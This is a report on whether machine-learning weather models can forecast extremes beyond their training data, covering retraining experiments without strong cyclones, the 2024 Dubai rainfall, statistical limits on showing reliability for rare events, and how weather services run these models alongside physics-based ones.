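Researchers can test whether a network can forecast events stronger than any it has seen by deleting the strong events from its training data, retraining it and testing it on events of that strength. Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2019 that used the Lorenz system, a small set of equations that behaves chaotically. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when it was trained on all of it, but performed very poorly on any part left out of its training data.

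In a 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues tested this with the original version of Nvidia's FourCastNet, which takes much less computing power to train than GraphCast. They took the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and deleted every map on which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the maps and nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-category hurricane scale.

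They also trained a version that left out a random quarter of the maps, none of which contained strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller dataset was itself harmful. Two other versions each left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, each starting from different random weights.

The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that the team classed as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours.

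| Deleted from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms strengthen realistically, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter of the maps, none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms all strengthen, many to well below 970 hectopascals |
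| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms all strengthen, many to well below 970 hectopascals |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023. The team made 255 forecasts of the storm with each version, using five networks and 51 starting maps. With strong cyclones in the training data, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in almost all the forecasts, about a day late. Without them, every forecast weakened the storm at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When the team started forecasts from storms that were already very strong, the network weakened them towards the pressures in its training data.

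A forecaster would have had no warning of this failure, because the version trained without strong cyclones was as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1–2 storms and on the tracks of the strongest storms.

The reduced data still contained many lows below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, but these did not help because they belonged to middle-latitude storms, in which wind and pressure are related differently than in a tropical cyclone. Strong tropical cyclones in other basins did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the full version did. It did worse on the other 10, perhaps because about half of the strong cyclones in the full data were in that basin. The North Atlantic test was easier, since only about 9% of the deleted maps came from there.

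Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model failed because it violated physical laws. In a mature cyclone, the force from the pressure difference balances the effects of rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, even the version trained on all the data failed to reproduce this balance, and it was not clearly better than the version trained without strong cyclones. They conclude that the missing examples were the main cause, so forcing the network to respect the balance might not have helped.

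In the experiment, FourCastNet could not extend what it learned from Category 1–2 storms to Category 5. A real gray swan would probably be closer to the training data, because today's models train on data that already include Category 5 storms. The retrained network did forecast pressures a few hectopascals below anything in its tropical training data, which might be enough when a storm narrowly breaks a record. Sun and colleagues expect other models to share the limitation because those models learn in the same way, but the team tested only FourCastNet.

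### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours on a 100 by 100 kilometre box around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest value for the same box in the training data was 33 millimetres. Sun and colleagues estimate that a day this wet occurs there about once in 154 years, with a 90% range of 38 to 140,000 years. The flooding caused about $3 billion in insured losses and five reported deaths.

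GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast peaks above 50 millimetres for the Dubai storm five days ahead, with the right timing and location. GraphCast forecast more than 40 millimetres even eight days ahead. FuXi forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead and 44 one day ahead. ECMWF has reported that its physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, but the paper did not compare the two kinds of model. The storm therefore shows that machine-learning models can forecast a rainfall total far beyond the local record, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

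Sun and colleagues consider two explanations. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker events near Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from comparable or stronger events in other regions and applies what it learned to Dubai. The training data included many winter storms between 20 and 50 degrees north from which the model could have learned this way. They had similar dynamics and at least as much rain, and the wettest produced 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

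To test whether GraphCast relied on these storms, the team capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai box at 30 millimetres in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the published GraphCast further on the altered data for 2008–2017. The retrained model's forecast for Dubai peaked just above 30 millimetres. The model still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 forecasts in 2024 hardly changed.

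This is good evidence that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai depends on rain in other regions, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The altered data contain false examples, in which violent storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain. Even a network that had learned the correct relationship between moisture and rain would unlearn it from such data. A fairer test would be to delete the storms and retrain GraphCast from scratch, which Sun and colleagues thought would take too much computation.

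They also looked for extrapolation in the five wettest similar storms of 2020–2023, which brought 90–100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres, although its training data contained wetter storms. Because GraphCast underestimated amounts within its training range, these forecasts provide little evidence about whether it could extrapolate beyond that range. Blurring probably explains part of the shortfall, as FuXi's much better one-day forecast for Dubai suggests. The forecaster's dilemma also applies, because the team chose these storms for their extreme rainfall.

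The university's own account, the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (October 2026), overstates the evidence in its title, though the full headline adds that the models do this by learning from other regions. Hassanzadeh said six months earlier, in GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026), that a model that has never seen a gray swan is unlikely to predict one reliably. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to regional gray swans and the second to global ones. Qiang Sun, the lead author, told Al Jazeera that the results don't mean AI can forecast every unprecedented extreme, according to Khaberni's *قبل وقوعها بـ8 أيام.. الذكاء الاصطناعي توقع أمطار دبي الاستثنائية* (2026).

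### Unfamiliar combinations

The Dubai storm was also a new combination for its region. The wind and the humidity were both high but within the local range, but the wind carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north. Suppose winds of 15 metres per second had previously brought only air with 8 grams of water per kilogram, and air with 12 grams had come only with winds of 8 metres per second. Wind speed times humidity would never have exceeded 120, but it would reach 180 when the strong wind and the moist air arrived together. Similar combinations had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, so translocation could explain this part of the forecast too.

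Models may do worse when a combination of conditions is rare everywhere. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclone tracks from 2020–2024. Pangu-Weather did better than physics-based models overall but worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. This result needs to be checked on storms that kept going straight, because scoring only storms that turned favors models that predict turns too often (the forecaster's dilemma).

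Familiar patterns can also help a model forecast part of an unusual event. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature in one place fell by 13.8 degrees in ten seconds. Messori and colleagues report that machine-learning models predicted the front's timing better three to four days ahead than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the front speculate that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, they timed this front well because its speed was typical, and would forecast an unusually slow front to arrive too early.

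### General dynamics or stored patterns?

These results could mean that the networks have learned general rules about how the atmosphere behaves and can apply them to situations they were not trained on. They could also mean that the networks recombine patterns from their training data and can forecast little beyond those patterns. The table compares what each interpretation predicts.

| Test | If the network learned general dynamics | If it recombines stored patterns | Result |
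|---|---|---|---|
| Delete strong cyclones in one basin | Little loss | Some loss, depending on how many examples remain elsewhere | Some loss |
| Delete strong cyclones everywhere | Still forecasts strong cyclones | Forecasts stop near the strongest remaining cyclone | Forecasts stopped near 980 hectopascals |
| Add an artificial dip in pressure that hardly occurs in nature | Realistic response | Unrealistic response | Broadly realistic, in Hakim and Masanam's test |
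| Delete a combination but keep its parts | Still forecasts the combination | Fails on the combination | No known test |

A model's ability to transfer patterns between regions does not show whether it can forecast an event unlike any in its training data, because it could transfer patterns with or without that ability. GraphCast applies the same weights at every point of its mesh, so it can use a pattern learned over the Mediterranean when forecasting over Arabia. Sun and colleagues suggest that an event that looks new on a map may lie between familiar examples in the network's internal representation.

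The cyclone experiment suggests that the network relied on stored patterns, at least for intensity. But a network that had learned real dynamics could also have failed, if the processes that drive a storm to Category 5 are barely visible in weaker storms. The answer may also depend on the kind of event. Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, describes a river-flow experiment in which a network trained without events rarer than once in five years still predicted events rarer than once in 100 years well. More rain usually means more river flow, and this relationship may be easier to extrapolate than the growth of a hurricane.

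A better experiment would repeat the deletion at several cutoffs. Researchers could remove cyclones below 988 hectopascals from one network's training data, below 980 from another's and below 970 from a third's, then test all three networks on the same storms. If each network's deepest forecast stopped a few hectopascals beyond its cutoff, the networks would be limited by the intensities in their training data. If the forecasts followed the real storms regardless of cutoff, the networks would have learned dynamics that extend to unseen intensities. Removing sharply turning storms, while keeping straight-moving ones and the steering winds that make storms turn, would similarly test whether a network can forecast an unseen combination of familiar conditions.

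An experiment that retrains a model without extremes should use an ensemble model, because the blur in deterministic forecasts weakens extremes even when the training data includes plenty of similar weather. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though Wessel and colleagues list retraining without extremes as one way to test how much forecasts depend on similar past events. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution against assuming that ensemble models share the extrapolation failure reported for deterministic ones. However, their own test uses thresholds beyond local records, and the training data may include the same weather at other locations.

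### Adding extremes to the training data

If missing examples are the main problem, developers can try to generate gray swans with a physics-based model, since giving more weight to rare events in the loss function does not help when the training data contains no gray swans. However, an ordinary simulation would have to cover thousands of years to produce a few once-in-a-millennium events.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed to simulate the rarest heatwaves by about a factor of 100. They start 400 simulations with PlaSim, a simplified climate model. At intervals, a neural network predicts where each simulation is heading. The algorithm copies those moving towards a heatwave, ends others, and gives each copy less weight in the statistics. If a simulation that counts for 1/400 becomes four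 copies, each counts for 1/1,600, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated probability of a heatwave.

With only 400 simulations, this method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years over France and the US Midwest, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The neural network, trained on 100 simulated years, did much worse alone. When it generated 50,000 summers, it misjudged the frequency of even once-in-a-decade heatwaves. Lancelin and colleagues could check these results against a very large PlaSim simulation, but nobody has an equivalent for the real atmosphere. They propose using the simulated heatwaves to train networks, but they did not test this, and PlaSim's heatwaves may differ from real ones.

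According to a GlobeNewswire press release, as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve a model's ability to forecast gray swans. The claim comes from the team itself and needs support from tests that also count false alarms, because adding extremes to the training data can make a model overestimate their likelihood. Suppose that, under certain conditions, one storm in 100 becomes extreme. If developers copy the extreme cases until there are ten for every 99 ordinary ones, a network trained directly on those data will estimate the chance at about 9%. Developers can correct for this with weights, as Lancelin and colleagues do in their statistics.

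Another method, used by Hakim and Agrawal (2026) in *Gray Swan Factory*, is to search for small changes to the starting weather map for a real storm that turn an ordinary forecast into an extreme one. They changed Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that turned west towards the US coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes and suggest using them as training data. The storms would also be useful as tests, but a model trained on them could learn any errors of the model that produced them.

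The best-tested way to enrich the training data is to add observed storms. Adding the IBTrACS cyclone record helped WeatherNext Cyclones forecast rapid intensification much better than the leading operational models (see the previous section). Because the model's input maps are coarser than those of ordinary global models, Alet and colleagues conclude that large-scale weather contains more information about a storm's strength than researchers had thought. Adding observations corrects the training data for past storms but does not supply examples of storms stronger than any on record.

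Developers can also change the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Standard noise follows a bell curve, where a value of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Under a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it occurs about once in 130. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports that models with Student-t noise covered extreme values significantly better on a high-resolution American dataset. Heavier-tailed noise makes large values easier to generate, but the network still has to learn from examples when they should occur.

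A more established remedy combines the two kinds of model. In the altered-rain experiment, GraphCast still forecast Dubai's winds and pressure correctly when it could no longer forecast the rain. A physics-based model could therefore take the large-scale weather from a network and calculate the local extreme itself. Messori and colleagues describe a test of this on the July 2023 floods in northern China. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead using large-scale weather from Pangu-Weather, compared with three days using the American global model GFS. The test covered only one flood and did not try large-scale weather from ECMWF's physics-based model.

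## How much evidence would show that a model is reliable for rare events?

If a model handles 300 independent extreme events without a failure, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 100 such events. Showing that it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 events without a failure. A year of global weather contains more than 100,000 record-breaking heat values, but perhaps only 20 to 120 separate heatwaves. The tests described so far can therefore help rank models, but they can't show that any model is that reliable.

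### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each extreme event with probability p, independently of the other events. Its chance of having no failures in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of having no failures in 100 events, so a clean record over 100 events is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The chance falls to 5% over 300 events, so a clean record of that length is stronger evidence.

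Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. A few failures raise the number of events needed, as the table shows.

| Failures observed | Events needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Events needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
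|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

To apply this to weather, researchers have to define an event and a failure. They might count each record-breaking heatwave as an event, and each forecast that gave it less than a 10% chance three days ahead as a failure. The alarmist from the earlier example, who forecasts a record every day, would never fail this test, so researchers also need to check how often warnings are followed by records.

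Checking a model's probabilities for rare events takes many events. If a model gives a 10% chance of a record on 300 independent occasions and its probabilities are right, about 30 records should follow, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 20 to 40. So 300 occasions are too few to distinguish a model whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time from one whose 10% forecasts come true 8% of the time.

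### From grid cells to heatwaves

Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records in 2020. If these were independent trials and a model forecast them all correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 54,000. But one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring grid cells on several days, and a model that misjudges the high-pressure system behind it will probably get most of those records wrong.

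The heatwave in the earlier example, which breaks records across 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres on five afternoons, produces about 9,000 records, so 18 like it would account for the whole year's total. A heatwave that covers 500 by 500 kilometres for three afternoons produces about 1,400, so it would take about 120 of those to reach the same total.

| What counts as one trial | Trials in 2020 | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed |
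|---|---|---|
| Each record in a grid cell | 162,751 | 1 in 54,000 |
| A heatwave of 500 by 500 km over three days | About 120 | 1 in 40 |
| A heatwave of 1,000 by 1,000 km over five days | About 18 | 1 in 6 |

These sizes are assumptions, and real heatwaves vary, but any realistic size greatly reduces the number of trials. At these rates, showing that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 100 heatwaves would take 2.5 to 17 years of global weather, and showing fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 25 to 170 years. A country with one record-breaking heatwave a year would need 300 years of its own weather to show even fewer than 1 in 100. Pooling heatwaves from the whole world is much faster, but it assumes that the model fails equally often everywhere, and WeatherNext 2's advantage over the IFS ensemble varied widely between regions.

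Treating a heatwave as a single trial is slightly too strict, because a model can be right in one part of it and wrong in another. A standard formula from survey statistics allows for this. If N records come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With groups of 9,000 and a correlation of 0.5, the 162,751 records are worth 36 trials, and with a correlation of only 0.1 they are worth 180. Separate heatwaves may also be linked, since one pattern in the jet stream can cause several at once.

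The problem is worst for the most extreme events. If the 28 heat cases in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test that were furthest beyond the old record all came from one heatwave, a model that forecast all 28 perfectly might still fail on up to 95% of such heatwaves.

Showing that one model is better than another takes much less evidence than showing that either is reliable. If HRES and GraphCast were equally good, each would be more accurate than the other in about half of heatwaves. With 18 independent heatwaves, 14 wins for one model would be enough to reject the hypothesis that they are equally good at the usual 5% level.

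### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

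Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. An observer who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after a test of 1,000 must have believed something close to that before the test began.

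In weather forecasting, physics can supply part of such a prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. The equations of motion have one, although the approximate formulas for clouds and soil have a weaker one. There is no comparable reason to trust a neural network beyond its training data, and Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment is evidence against doing so.

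Running several models side by side helps less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi also made errors on the same records.

Updating a system also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce a worse one. Developers can rerun a new weather model on old events, but for a neural network only the events outside its training data are a fair test. Developers also want to train on recent extremes, and they can't then use those events as fair tests. Physics-based models have less of this problem because scientists tune only a few constants to past weather. For example, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 years of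 forecasts that ECMWF's physics-based model made for past dates.

The argument has exceptions. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) demonstrates that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves describe one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to meet their requirement.

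In routine use, machine-learning weather models make a few forecasts a day, and Pangu-Weather could run a million test forecasts in about 16 days. But those tests would need a million independent weather situations to start from, including enough extremes, and the observed record has far too few.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that when testing becomes easy, the main doubt shifts to whether the test can be trusted, including the standard used to judge which answers are correct. For weather models, that standard is the reference data. About half of the ERA5 heat records in 2022 were missing from the HRES analysis, so a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on grid-cell records would mean little until researchers had settled which records were real.

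### What no score can measure

Even with plenty of data, a score can fail to reveal a serious error in the tail of a forecast. Suppose the true chance that a town reaches 45 degrees is 1 in 10,000 on any summer day, or about once a century. One forecaster gives this chance, and another gives zero but is otherwise identical. The CRPS squares the gap between the probabilities, so the second forecaster's expected score is worse by less than a ten-millionth of a degree. Scores for real models typically differ by hundredths of a degree, so no realistic test would detect the mistake. Scoring only the temperatures above the record doesn't help, because the squared gap is just as small there.

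*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a general version of this result for the opposite error, a forecast tail that is too heavy. For any proper score, one can construct a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

A forecast can be wrong about the most extreme values and still score almost as well as the true distribution. If the true temperature can never exceed 50 degrees, a forecaster could take the true distribution and add a one-in-a-million chance of 60. The highest possible temperature in the forecast rises from 50 to 60 however small the added chance is, while the score hardly changes. The same problem affects measures of how quickly probabilities fall as values become more extreme, and of how strongly the extremes of two variables, such as wind and rain, tend to occur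 together. Asking forecasters for one of these properties directly, as a single number, doesn't work either, because no scoring function makes the true value always the best answer.

Some scores are still useful for extremes. The Brier score tests the chance of passing a fixed record, which is not one of the affected properties. Brehmer and Strokorb note that scores are also better at assessing high quantiles and the average value beyond a quantile. For those, the main obstacle is again the small number of events. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

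Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together does not solve the problem. They suggest checking tail calibration directly, by comparing how often and by how much observed values exceed a high threshold with what the forecasts implied. They tested this on one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using two statistical corrections of the IFS ensemble that differed only in the shape of the distribution they assumed. One scored about 1% better on the CRPS but was badly wrong about heavy rain because its tail was too thin. The other was reliable even for heavy rain, so a weather service that chose by average score would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings.

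A forecaster who gives the same long-run distribution every day passes the basic tail calibration check, so good tail calibration does not show that a forecast contains useful information about a particular storm. The check also needs independent events. The study's significance tests treat 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements as independent, although one band of rain can cross many stations in a day. Only about 400 pairs exceeded the highest threshold, 15 millimetres.

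### Extrapolating from milder extremes

Extreme-value statistics estimates the chance of very rare values from the pattern of less rare ones. Researchers choose a high threshold t and fit a curve to the amounts by which observations exceed it. For most distributions, the right curve is close to

P(Y > t + x, given Y > t) = (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, there is a highest possible value.

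Small errors in γ can greatly change the estimated probability of extreme temperatures. With a threshold of 35 degrees and σ = 2, a γ of −0.2 gives a maximum possible temperature of 45 degrees, and a γ of −0.1 gives 55. Among days above 35 degrees, the chance of exceeding 42 is 0.24% in the first case and 1.3% in the second, more than five times as high.

Lancelin and colleagues tested the method on summers simulated by PlaSim, the simplified climate model. They knew the true heatwave frequencies from 50,000 runs, and they fitted the curve to 100 sets of 400 summers. The true frequencies fell within the spread of the estimates, but for heatwaves that occur once in 10,000 years, that spread was up to four times as wide as with their own rare-event method. Each set was about ten times as long as the 39 years of ERA5 data used to train GraphCast's early version and its rivals.

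When this method is used to estimate how often extreme weather occurs, the result does not depend on the kind of forecast model being tested. Researchers could also apply it to a model's errors to estimate how often the model will be badly wrong, but then the kind of model matters a great deal. The method assumes that errors beyond the data follow the same pattern as those within it. Sun and colleagues' network trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms, and a curve fitted to its errors on Category 1 and 2 storms would not have predicted that failure.

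### Testing on simulated climates

Climate models can simulate thousands of years of weather, including events more extreme than any on record. Watson points out that some simulations contain weeks that exceed earlier temperature records by more than five standard deviations. By comparison, many studies define extreme heat as the hottest 1–10% of days, which occur on average once every 10 to 100 days.

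Researchers could test a forecast model on such an archive by starting it from a simulated weather map a few days before a heatwave, then comparing its forecast with the weather the climate model produced. If each heatwave came from a different simulated year, they could reasonably treat the heatwaves as independent and apply the rule of three. They would also need to test the model on ordinary days to count false alarms.

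Lancelin and colleagues estimate that accurate statistics require a record at least ten times as long as the average gap between events, so a once-in-1,000-years heatwave needs 10,000 simulated years. They could do 50,000 runs only because their climate model, PlaSim, is so simple. Its grid represents France with three by three points, which is far too coarse to test forecasts of local peaks.

This test can favor some kinds of model over others. A network trained on ERA5 has learned an atmosphere that differs from the simulated one, so it could fail because of the climate model's errors. A physics-based model that shares formulas with the climate model would have an advantage, just as models tend to do best against the reference data they were trained on. Researchers could remove the network's disadvantage by retraining it on ordinary simulated years and testing it on the extreme ones, but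 they would then be testing the network's design rather than the version that weather services use.

### Making rare events cheaper to simulate

Rare-event sampling, the method behind Lancelin and colleagues' simulated heatwaves, needs far fewer runs. Every five days, the neural network makes 100 forecasts from each of the 400 simulations, and the algorithm tends to copy the simulations whose average forecast for the target week is hottest. The weights attached to the copies keep the estimated frequencies correct on average even when the network is wrong, so a poor network mainly makes the method less efficient.

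The choice of which runs to copy still matters. An older version of the method copied the simulations that were hottest at the time. It found almost no heatwaves more extreme than a once-in-100-years event, which falsely suggested an upper limit on the heat. It missed them because a heatwave that arrives with a new high-pressure system barely shows in the temperature beforehand. Even the new method did not save a factor of 100 everywhere. Over France, its gain in precision peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

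The team did not use these heatwaves to test forecast models, but the weights would make this possible without the forecaster's dilemma. If the researchers kept every simulation, including the mild ones, and counted each according to its weight, a model that forecast heatwaves too often would be penalized at the correct rate. They would still have fewer than 400 independent trials, because copies of a simulation share the same weather until the algorithm splits them.

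As with a test on a large archive, the results would be tied to PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues say that they did not examine how well PlaSim's rare events match real ones. The test could also be misleading if the network that chooses the simulations resembles the model being tested. If both fail to predict a certain kind of heatwave, the algorithm will rarely copy the runs that lead to it, and the test will contain few examples of the events on which the model is weakest.

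### Making a storm on purpose

Hakim and Agrawal took a more direct approach when they turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy. They used NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, because they could calculate how each small change to its starting map would alter the forecast. They set a target pressure for a point near the US coast two days later, then changed the map slightly 1,000 times, each time in the direction that brought the forecast closer to the target. Penalties kept the changes small and discouraged sudden jumps in the first hour of the forecast.

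The resulting storm's central pressure depends on how strongly the researchers penalized changes to the starting map. It was 919 hectopascals with their original penalty, 940 (about the same as Sandy's) with a penalty five times as large, and 896 with none. Because the researchers chose the penalty, the method can show that a storm is possible in the model but not how likely it is. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a storm that came close. The disturbance that merged with the hurricane was also about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured on the nearby coast at that time of year.

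One could test a forecast model by starting it from the altered map and checking whether it produces the same storm. If it doesn't, no observation can show which model is right, because the storm never happened. The search also favours anything that brings the forecast closer to the target, including errors in NeuralGCM, which is partly a neural network trained on ERA5. A model without those errors might correctly forecast a weaker storm and appear to fail the test. Hakim and Agrawal ran finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM from the same map and still got a very deep storm (929 hectopascals in the finest version), but these versions share much of the same design and training. A high-resolution physics-based model would be a more independent check, and it would also represent the hurricane's core, which NeuralGCM's grid is too coarse to resolve.

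Watson suggests a simpler test that needs no reference data. Researchers can gradually strengthen an unusual feature in a model's input, far beyond anything on record, and see whether the forecast changes smoothly. A forecast that suddenly stopped responding would suggest a limit like the one in the cyclone experiment. A smooth response would be weaker evidence, because a forecast can change smoothly and still be wrong.

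These tests can find failures, and one confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model can handle such storms. But the tests can't set an upper bound on how often the model fails. Even if it passed on 300 manufactured storms, the rule of three would not apply, because nobody knows how often the real atmosphere produces storms like them.

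## What checks do weather services keep when they use these models?

ECMWF and the national weather services of the United States, Germany and China now run machine-learning models every day, and all of them still run physics-based models. No service can test a model on enough rare events to know how often it will fail, so they need other ways to catch a missed extreme. Most of these checks work only if the models make different mistakes, and models with the same design and training data often make the same ones.

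### Which services run them, and since when

ECMWF (2025) introduced its machine-learning model, the AIFS, to "run side by side" with its physics-based system, the IFS. The ensemble version followed four months later. ECMWF (2025) reports that it outperforms physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, but calls the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes linking the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. The AIFS ensemble has a grid spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble.

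In the United States, NOAA's main aim was to deliver forecasts faster and with less computing. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, which carries the agency's announcement, reports that its AIGFS model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based GFS. AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further. NOAA also runs an ensemble version, AIGEFS, and HGEFS, which combines AIGEFS with its physics-based ensemble.

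Germany's weather service, DWD, trained its own model, AICON, on a reconstruction of past weather made with its physics-based model, ICON. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in their paper *AICON* that DWD now bases its weather warnings partly on the model's forecasts.

| Model | Operational since | Starting maps from | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS (single forecast) | 25 February 2025 | ECMWF | ERA5, then ECMWF analyses |
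| AIFS ensemble | 1 July 2025 | ECMWF | ERA5, then ECMWF analyses |
| AIGFS | December 2025 | NOAA | ERA5, then ECMWF and NOAA analyses |
| AICON | 2 March 2026 | DWD | DWD's own reconstruction, covering 15 years |

China's weather service developed its Fengqing model with Tsinghua University in 2024 (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026, *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"*). It has since introduced the model nationwide, and officials told China Daily that forecasters use it together with traditional numerical forecasts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center could consult Google's cyclone model during the 2025 season, but they wrote the official forecasts themselves.

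### Trial periods

ECMWF ran the AIFS four times a day for 16 months before adopting it, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Most of that trial tested earlier versions, and the adopted version still had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected six months later.

DWD ran AICON around the clock for six months, while its forecasters compared it with ICON and other models in their daily work. The evaluation showed that at long lead times, AICON produces implausibly heavy rain at single grid points along coasts, always in the same places. A forecaster who knows this can ignore this rain, but an automatic warning system would need a rule to filter it out.

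Trials are good at finding faults that recur every week but much worse at finding failures on rare events, because a country with one record-breaking heatwave a year may have none during a six-month trial. DWD's trial ran from September to March, so its forecasters did not watch AICON through a summer. The team also ran the model over the previous summer's weather and scored it against measurements, but few of those days can have been record-breaking.

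DWD also accepted worse scores to keep detail in its forecasts. Göcke and colleagues first trained a coarse version of AICON on 24-hour sequences, and it had a lower RMSE than ICON for many variables. But it lost detail at scales below 1,000 kilometres, so they trained the final model on single three-hour steps. That model is better than ICON near the ground in the first days, but worse on surface pressure after about day two. Retaining detail should help with extremes if AICON puts it in the right place.

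### Running both kinds of model

If a physics-based model forecasts a record and a machine-learning model does not, a forecaster at least knows to look more closely. How much this helps depends on how often the models miss the same events. In Biegert and colleagues' October paper, HRES detected 53 of every 100 heat records in 2022 and GraphCast detected 30. At those rates, a service that investigated whenever either model forecast a record would catch 67 of the 100 if the models' misses were independent. The total would stay at 53 if HRES also caught every record that GraphCast caught.

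A second machine-learning model probably adds less, because these models tend to make errors on the same events, as Zhang and colleagues found. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather would together catch 43 records if their misses were independent, but the real figure is probably closer to the 30 that GraphCast catches alone.

The services' own models are also closely related. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison project supported by the UN's World Meteorological Organization. Of the six machine-learning models that services contributed, five were trained on ERA5, and four of those were then trained further on ECMWF's analyses. The Canadian, Japanese and American models all follow GraphCast's design. In ten-day forecasts, all six had too little wind energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 kilometres. If the three GraphCast-style models agree that a storm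 will be mild, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models. The physics-based models in the project are more varied because services developed them separately over decades.

Running models in parallel can fail as a check even when they disagree, because forecasters still have to decide which one to believe. If they have seen the machine-learning model do better all year, they may well trust it on a day when it is wrong.

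### Blending the two

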